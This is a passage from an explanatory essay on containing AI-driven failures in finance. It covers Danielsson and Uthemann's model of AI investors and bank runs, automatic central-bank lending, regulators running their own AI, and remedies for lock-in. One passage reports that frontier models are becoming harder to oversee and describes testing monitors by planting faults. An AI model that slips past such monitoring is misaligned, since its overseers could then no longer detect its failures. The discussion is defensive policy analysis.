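The group advising British regulators has proposed four steps for containing AI failures, according to the Bank of England's minutes of the June 2026 meeting: identify the kind of failure, detect its signs, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls chosen in advance. The last step saves time because people have already decided what to do. The group also pointed out that some errors spread slowly through many firms and become visible only when someone compares the firms. A monitor inside one firm would miss these errors.

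### Emergency lending without a meeting

Danielsson and Uthemann want financial authorities to be able to respond to a crisis as fast as private AI can cause one. In their model, each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money at once, or stays. The system's *resilience* is the share of investors who would have to run to cause a crisis. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis. AI investors always get out in time if they run, while human investors succeed with probability *p*. If a share *m* of the investors are AI, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below

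(*c* / *b*) × [(1 − *m*) × *p* + *m*].

Suppose *c* is half of *b* and *p* is 0.6. The threshold is 30% if all investors are human, 40% if half are AI and 50% if all are AI. A financial system with a resilience of 35% therefore survives if all investors are human but collapses if half are AI. Investors who can get out more reliably are more willing to run, which makes staying riskier for everyone else. The result depends on the assumption that AI is better at getting out, and the model doesn't estimate how much better it is in practice.

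One proposal is for central banks to offer emergency support that starts automatically at a level announced in advance. Suppose a bond is worth €100, a fund can sell it for €88 at the start of a panic, and the price will drop to €70 if everyone sells. A fund that expects others to sell should sell immediately. But if the central bank has promised to buy at €90, the fund does better to wait. If every fund reasons this way, the panic may never start and the central bank may not have to buy anything.

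Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case, partly because a known guarantee encourages risk-taking. A fund that could lose €30 on each bond needs at least €30 of its own money per bond to be sure of surviving. With the guarantee it needs only €10, so it can buy three times as many bonds with the same money. Danielsson thinks good design can keep this problem small. Limits on borrowing and a high fee for using the support would help, but the central bank would have to set both before a crisis.

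They also want authorities to run their own AI and connect it to the AI of private firms. The authority could ask each firm's system how it would respond to a proposed measure, combine the answers, and repeat the process until the answers stopped changing. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, but AI could run many more rounds. Cost is a serious obstacle. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), the two economists estimate that a capable private AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, and suggest that authorities work with suppliers in their own country.

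### Who corrects the corrector

An authority that buys its AI from the same suppliers as the banks may miss the same risks they do. Danielsson and Uthemann warn of a "risk monoculture", in which firms with similar models and data all misjudge a risk in the same way. They also argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because crises are rare and each is different. Danielsson estimates that one occurs every 43 years. Both arguments apply to an authority's AI as well, which weakens the case for relying on it in an emergency. Asking firms' systems how they would react may fill some of the gaps, but answers given in calm conditions may not match what the systems do in a crisis.

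The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A monitor that worked on last year's models therefore may not work on this year's, so an authority has to keep testing it, for example by planting faults and checking whether the monitor catches them.

A second AI watching the monitor would need checking too, so it helps if the last safeguard is simple enough for people to check completely. For example, anyone can verify whether an index has fallen 7%. But the safeguard based on that test relied on one company's calculation of the index, so the American working group recommended that a separate organisation calculate it as well.

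People also need to be able to change a safeguard that turns out to be harmful. China's breaker failed to calm the market, but a single regulator had the authority to suspend it and did so on its fourth day. The American limits of 1997 took about six months to correct after they first halted trading.

### Which remedies help with lock-in

Most of these remedies deal with fast damage. The table shows how far each also helps people to leave a lasting arrangement.

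| Remedy | Fast damage | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers and price limits | Stop it from growing | No help |
| Batch auctions | Reduce the reward for speed | No help |
| Cancelled trades and delayed payments | Undo part of it | Help only before people build on the decisions |
| Expiry dates | Too slow | Help if there is an alternative |
| Fallback capacity | Keeps services running during a stop | Provides an alternative |
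| Automated monitors | Detect and block it | Can warn of growing dependence |
| Automatic emergency lending | Can prevent a panic | No help, and may create dependence |

In the town with the shopping agent, a circuit breaker could stop a burst of mistaken orders but wouldn't lower the operator's fees. For that, the town needs an alternative to the operator. A law could require the operator to publish its technical standard and let households take their purchase records to a competitor. The operator would lose some of its power to charge high fees, so it would probably fight the law.

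Expiry dates could help the shops if all their contracts end on the same day, because the shops can then move to a new standard together. Suppose instead that the town has twelve shops with three-year contracts, and one contract ends every three months. When a shop's contract ends, the other eleven are still tied to the agent, so it renews.
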